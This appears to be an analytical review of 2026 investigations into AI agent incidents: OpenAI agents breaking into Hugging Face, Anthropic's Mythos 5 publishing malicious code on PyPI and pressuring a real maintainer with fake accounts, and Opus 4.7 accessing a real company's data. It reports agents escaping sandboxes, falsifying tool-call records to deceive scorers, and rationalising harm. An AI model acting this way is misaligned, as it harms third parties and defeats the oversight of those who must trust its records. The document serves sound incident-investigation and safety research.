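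Security filters initially blocked some of the work because the transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI had to provide a version of Sol without the filters. Hugging Face had a similar problem when it investigated the intrusion, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). An investigator without the developer's help may be unable to use the best available models to read the evidence.

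The analysts also made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls.

They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the change, even though those agents had no authority to approve it.

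The team saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but doubts it would have noticed a lie. Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators were in effect asking one participant to report on the others.

Errors like these affect the report's findings to different degrees. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, few enough for people to read, and only three to six were real. Reading them removed the false alarms but couldn't reveal cases the search had missed. Some counts also depended heavily on definitions. A strict search found that at least 20 percent of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches put the figure at about 50 percent.

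Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, and that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. Both claims seem right, but having people independently label even 100 random passages would have provided a rough error rate for the motive table.

### Records that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, contain falsified tool calls, where the command shown differs from the one the computer ran. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer they expected, but the investigators were reading the same transcripts.

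The team could spot these cases because the agents hadn't altered their chains of thought. An agent would write that it was about to test the technique, the transcript would show a result that didn't match the command, and the agent would then write that the test had worked. Investigators would normally trust the record of an agent's actions more than the agent's account of them, but in these cases the account revealed that the record was false.

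All the falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests. Extensive tampering might leave no trace, but the team argues that hiding it completely would take far more skill than these tests did. If agents had reached that level, some transcripts should show attempts of intermediate skill, and the team found none. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the AI analysts recognising intermediate attempts, and their final search had missed some of the simple ones.

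A record the agents could not access would be a better safeguard. Hugging Face's server logs, for example, could confirm what its servers received, regardless of what a transcript showed. The team relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in.

### What OpenAI reported itself

OpenAI (2026) had separately brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done inside the two companies' networks. It published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as the METR and Redwood study. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the METR and Redwood study is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

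The shorter report covers more of the history. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article, it traces the behaviour to May, more than two months before the attack, and blames a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report also shows that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. After 13 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

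Only OpenAI's report covers training. Cotra interprets it to mean that some training runs rewarded attempts to break out of a sandbox, and may have rewarded using the software store as a message board. She adds that training could not have rewarded the whole plan, since no agent had attacked Hugging Face during training. This explanation of the behaviour is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

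OpenAI's technical report states in a heading that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, a claim that would matter a great deal to its customers. Wijk and colleagues think it likely that the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they didn't assess this either.

The two reports agree on the main events, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. This agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reports would be, because OpenAI supplied the outside team's data and the team's findings informed OpenAI's report.

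### Who sets the terms

OpenAI had come under pressure to disclose more within days of its first announcement. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a thorough review and a public report, and that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. The METR and Redwood study met part of the demand for disclosure, on terms that OpenAI largely controlled.

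OpenAI limited the team to the period from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. This period excluded the earlier message boards and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which Dwarkesh considers the most concerning part of the story. The agreement also excluded three topics in METR's July framework: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

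OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in the private version, and the team paraphrased others. It removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the main model. In return, the team could describe the terms of the agreement and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement. The team stated that it had not. Readers therefore know whether, in the team's judgement, the cuts affected the conclusions, but other experts still can't check the evidence.

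Air accident investigators have much more power. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine and can compel companies to produce evidence. People were calling for a similar body for AI before this incident, and the incident illustrates the case for one. Cotra told Dwarkesh that there is no mandatory or industry-wide process for tracking and reporting such incidents.

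METR accepted narrower terms because companies don't currently have to let outsiders in. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI was forthcoming and set a strong precedent.

The decision seems to have been right for this incident. Without it, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. The team also published about six weeks after the attack, much faster than most air accident inquiries. But the admission about drafting is the best argument for a body with legal powers, because even honest investigators who depend on invitations have to think about getting the next one. An official body would still need a great deal of computing power, staff who can read these transcripts, and a rule requiring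 companies to keep the model available for supervised reruns.

### Traces on public websites

An investigator outside the company may not know which company to ask. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects reports based on traces that agents leave on the public internet. Transluce published five between 23 September and 14 October 2026, three of them on its volunteer blog.

The first investigation concerned urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for malicious content and publishes its reports. Addresses that agents submit to such a service can stay publicly visible. On urlquery.net, Transluce found what it describes as early rogue agent activity and attempted hacking. A second investigation found that agents appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites.

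In a third case, someone or something used public web services to analyse a recording of the jazz pianist Erroll Garner in order to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. One of the two attempts spread its code across 42 web addresses. A person could have done this, but it was more likely an agent with web access and no ordinary way to run code. The traces identify the task quite precisely, but not the model or its operator, which Transluce lists as unknown.

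Transluce reaches the same conclusion about a set of searches through five historical newspaper archives, which it calls only a possible new agent task. In another case, it names the models involved, which include versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok. While working on public benchmarks, these models tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks meant to block bots. Transluce did not establish that any of these attempts succeeded.

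Traces on the public web give an investigator less access than Dehghantanha and Homayoun's black-box level, at which the investigator at least knows which system to test. Without the prompt, an investigator can't tell whether an operator told the agent to get round a restriction or the agent did so unprompted. They also can't examine the agent's stated reasons without the transcript. The traces can't show how common the behaviour is, because they come only from agents that happened to use services that publish what they receive.

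An investigator could give the Garner question to several candidate models in a restricted sandbox and see which ones spread code across web addresses. That would narrow the list of candidates, but several models might do the same thing, and the original agent may have had different tools or instructions. The investigator would need an operator's logs containing the same 42 addresses to confirm which agent it was.

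## Investigations that could rerun the model: the Claude incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be why they attacked. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed the models' reasoning as well as poor security. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it withdrew the July explanation, which was based only on the models' own statements.

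The July transcripts hadn't changed, but Anthropic had since questioned the models, rerun them on edited transcripts, and examined their activations and training. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack could do very little of this because OpenAI had closed its main model to research. Anthropic's assessment is probably the fullest published use of these methods on real incidents.

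### Four break-ins

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret data. One outside company built all the exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Each run involved a single agent and lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

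| Model | What it did | How it described its target | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database | Simulated | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Part of a sealed replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
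| Opus 4.7 | Copied a real company's user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | A note that forbade access |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine and took credentials | Part of the exercise | Not tested |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model had read that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a certain Python package, and that nobody had registered the package's name. It set out to publish malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Opening a PyPI account required an email address, so the model looked for a phone number to get one, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

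PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the scanners leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

### What the first search missed

In July, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Preparing for an outside review had therefore improved the evidence before the review began.

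Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

Finding four out of four is a weak test of the search. A method that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first pass relies on traces that a model can't explain away, but the second relies on a model's reading of a transcript, which Anthropic's own tests give reason to doubt. The monitor misled by Mythos 5's reasoning would probably have missed the research model's incident too if the research model hadn't noticed the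 harm and written about it. Anthropic could estimate what the search missed by randomly sampling outgoing connections from its network logs and checking whether the search had flagged the matching transcripts.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it could recognise

Mythos 5 considered that its surroundings might be real. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In the next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software and not okay. It then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

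Separate instances of Mythos 5 that saw the tool results in isolation mostly took them as evidence of a real system. The model hardly ever did so during the incident. It treated the results as part of a simulation in 72 percent of its actions and did not address whether the system was real in 27 percent.

This is good evidence that Mythos 5 misread what it saw, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Anthropic asked the separate instances directly whether each result was real, and they had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access. A model that trusted its prompt had good reason to be sceptical at first. Suppose it began with a 1 percent chance that it was on the real internet, and each new sign was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After n independent signs, the odds that the internet was real would be:

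odds = (1/99) × 3ⁿ

That gives a probability of 45 percent after four signs and 99.8 percent after ten. The prompt could therefore excuse the model's early mistakes, but Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions after it reached the internet. The signs were not independent, since a complete replica of the internet would produce all of them. But it is hard to imagine anyone building a replica with working payment pages and security companies that respond to new packages just for a hacking exercise.

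Its answers to follow-up questions also suggest bias, because for most of the run it became less willing to acknowledge possible harm while the evidence of a real internet grew.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic also restarted the run at action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and edited the preceding tool result. When the researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of runs with or without those signs. When the run was restarted earlier, at action 58, the model acted outside its sandbox in about 74 to 89 percent of runs, and the edits again made no clear difference.

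These reruns are the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had acted because it was confident that its target was simulated, weakening that confidence should have made it act less often.

In another edit, however, the researchers added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never tried to upload the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. So what it wrote about simulation was probably relevant. Mythos 5 seems to have carried on until it had no room to doubt that the host was real. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which seems a better description than either an honest mistake or a deliberate attack on targets the model knew to be real.

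The researchers also inserted a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing Mythos 5 read before its next action, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. It stopped 55 percent of the time if it had taken one turn since the message, and 40 percent after three turns. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, and reports the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

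All these reruns began partway through an attack, so the model may have been continuing a pattern already in its transcript. They are therefore better evidence about why Mythos 5 continued the attack than about why it started.

### Faint signs in the activations

Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of them, a natural language autoencoder, the tool that puts activations into words, produced text indicating that the environment was real. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2 percent in similar sentences, although the model had written no such words there.

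Anthropic says these results only "weakly suggest" a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state, and even that may be too strong. In one example, the autoencoder's text described a loaded payment page as "real", which may just mean that the page worked properly. The figure of 44 in 234 is also hard to interpret without the same count from runs where the environment actually was simulated.

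Mythos 5 called its actions harmless in 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, and the autoencoder's text consistently described 103 of these answers as rationalisation. Anthropic points out that text about "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the answer, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue. Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5 would hardly have changed if it had left out the activations.

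### A real company that seemed to be part of the exercise

Opus 4.7's actions did not depend on believing it was in a simulation. It took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it called the company's site real and referred to 433 "real app users". When Anthropic interrupted it with questions, it answered 89 percent of the time that the company was real and 75 percent of the time that it had permission to access the system. It usually assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers.

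The reruns fit that account. Anthropic counted how often the model went on to access the company's system after different edits:

| Edit to the transcript | Accessed the system | Including attempts to change data, bypass a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
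| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference in the reruns, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. This matches the model's stated reason, making it the best-supported explanation in the assessment. The model questioned its permission or the system's ownership in only 1.5 percent of reruns, so the explanation does not excuse it. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not.

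The difference from Mythos 5 matters to an investigator because it changes the remedy. A clear statement of scope in the prompt might well have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but would be much less reliable with a model that stops obeying it after a few turns.

### A model that stopped

The unreleased research model lost its target midway through the exercise, when the test environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet, and wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether that internet was real, deciding that it was in a sealed replica. Separate instances judged that 66 percent of the evidence pointed to a real internet, compared with 31 percent for the model itself. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because this model was actively considering the question. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached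 the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

After attacking neighbouring machines on the network for several hundred actions, the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns, though someone who read only the transcript might reasonably credit it with restraint. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

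The company's name mattered, since the model did not stop in any rerun where the researchers replaced that name with a fictitious one. Allowing the model to end a broken exercise without penalty had a much larger effect. With that instruction, it quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had a similar problem. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. An investigator should find out early whether an agent had a working way to stop, because this is easy to check and fixing it requires no new training. The broken command doesn't explain why the model went on to break into somebody else's machine, and Anthropic has studied that incident much less closely than the others.

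### Building the situation again

Four incidents are too few to show how common the behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one, models could complete a capture-the-flag task only by going outside its stated scope. In another, models doing ordinary software and data work could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in the first scenario, and the share in which it tried to leave its sandbox in the second.

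| Model | Severely harmful act | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, but they did no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7 on severely harmful acts. Those results look more like Mythos 5 was unusually bad than like the models are steadily improving. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement. By Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst in every replication.

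Mythos 5 never committed a severely harmful act while writing that both the systems and people it encountered were real. In 76 percent of its harmful runs, it treated everything as simulated, and in the other 24 percent it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. An investigator can learn little about the original incident from this, because the model correctly doubted that the replica was real. The automated auditor that ran the scenarios was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

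Anthropic also created a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and put its own models in the position of OpenAI's agents. None of its production models attacked. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating, and that version attacked in 38 percent of runs.

### Looking for the source in training

Only Anthropic could look for a cause in the training. It used classifiers to find training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, justified breaking it and then did so. For Mythos 5, the rate was 3.4 percent early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 percent late. Episodes in which it excused misconduct on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated were rarer, at about 0.025 percent. Most occurred in computer-use tasks in which a fault made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model paid for a ticket with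 a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox.

These rates fell during training, and Anthropic infers that its training did not directly encourage the behavior. That inference is reasonable for the mild cases, which are all the classifiers found. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how closely these cases relate to what Mythos 5 did on PyPI. The severe form could have developed from a different behavior that training did reward.

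Anthropic suspects that rewarding cheating during training led to the attack. In the August post, it described training a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or could have exploited. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while production models did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can lead to such attacks, but not that it did so in this incident.

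According to the analysis, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release. The training for one included early forms of environments that teach restraint, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it more usable and the company's tests showed only a slight difference in alignment.

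After the incidents, Anthropic measured the effect of more training of this kind. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning averaged about 5.2. The final Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a branch trained from the same checkpoint with more of these environments averaged 2.8. Anthropic now says that leaving these environments out was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

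A training run is much better evidence than counts of suspicious episodes. But the checkpoint already scored worse than the finished model, so the bias was there before the two branches split. The experiment identifies something that would have reduced the problem, but the source of the problem is still unknown. The released version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. This might make a model less inclined to ask whether it should attack a stranger, but Anthropic doesn't report testing the penalty separately.

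Anthropic also admits in the August post that, before April, it found that some training runs had accidentally trained on models' chains of thought. It tries to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning, which would make the transcripts less trustworthy. The post doesn't say which models were affected.

### A software maintainer and several fake accounts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own with Mythos 5 in the last week of July. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within an hour.

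AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student in Texas warned the maintainer, and the agent used another fake account to try to discredit the student. The maintainer refused the code.

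AISI found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without leaving its scope. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent also left its scope in other runs where it had the instructions it needed. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Anthropic found no such coordination in its own four incidents.

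In AISI's test, unlike Anthropic's, nobody had left the internet open by mistake. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored". AISI had general security monitoring, but it did not monitor the agents' actions in real time.

### Asking the model and letting it act

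In August, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had understood that it was dealing with real people. On 23 October it published a study of the causes, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restarted the run just before the model submitted its malicious code. They used the test's ordinary compaction process to replace the transcript with a summary, and added up to 16 pieces of information to it, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator inventing the tool results, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

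With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary that the model read once and that was further back in the transcript with each step. Anthropic's own reminders lost much of their effect within three turns. The two attacks also differed, and Mythos 5 was closer to completing the one at AISI. Testing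 the same sentence at different distances from the action, in both transcripts, would help settle this.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One common argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so its presence doesn't indicate whether the maintainer is a human or an AI. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested.

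Careless reasoning would probably produce some errors in the other direction too, so this one-sidedness supports the charge of motivated reasoning. But the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and they may have been more lenient toward poor arguments for the correct conclusion.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

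The simulator is another possible source of error. A model that detects invented tool results may attack because it correctly infers that nobody will get hurt, yet still answer a direct question in line with the summary. AISI excluded GPT-6 Astra from these experiments because the model suspected a simulation too often. Mythos 5 may have had similar suspicions in some runs, but that wouldn't explain what it did to a real maintainer in July.

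### Where the two investigations agree

Anthropic published its own analysis of the AISI incident the same day, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. AISI found much higher attack rates for other models than Anthropic did. Its researchers restarted the run when the malicious code was ready to submit, so every model started with a nearly finished plan, which may explain some of the difference.

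Both organisations concluded that Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its targets were real, and that it often continued even after admitting it might cause harm. Both also found that it behaved worse than the other models they tested. Their findings support each other more strongly than those of OpenAI's report and the METR and Redwood study, because AISI designed and ran its own experiments with access to the full chain of thought. However, the two teams discussed their findings as they worked, so they may share some mistakes. Each was also investigating a failure it was partly responsible for, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model.

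XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents improved training and awareness of being evaluated as competing explanations for the newest models' better behaviour. AISI's researchers think that awareness may partly explain why Opus 5.5, released in September, did not attack in their reruns. Both explanations could be right. Anthropic could test the awareness explanation by suppressing the activations associated with evaluation while the model runs, as it did with Mythos Preview, and seeing whether the attacks return.

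The findings about activations, training and the 481 million transcripts come only from Anthropic. AISI says it could not assess how training had shaped the behaviour without detailed information about the training process. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so other researchers can check Anthropic's reading of what Mythos 5 wrote. Most of them can't repeat the reruns, because only approved organisations have access to the model.

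METR has broader terms at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and gives it access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents happened. Anthropic's staff are allowed to share confidential information with METR. The investigation was initially set to last eight weeks, with the option for the two sides to extend it. AISI has also agreed to share its transcripts with METR for an independent review. In its summary of the agreement, Anthropic mentions transcripts and staff but does not say whether METR can rerun the models or search the training data. METR would need that access to check the conclusions that nobody outside Anthropic has tested.
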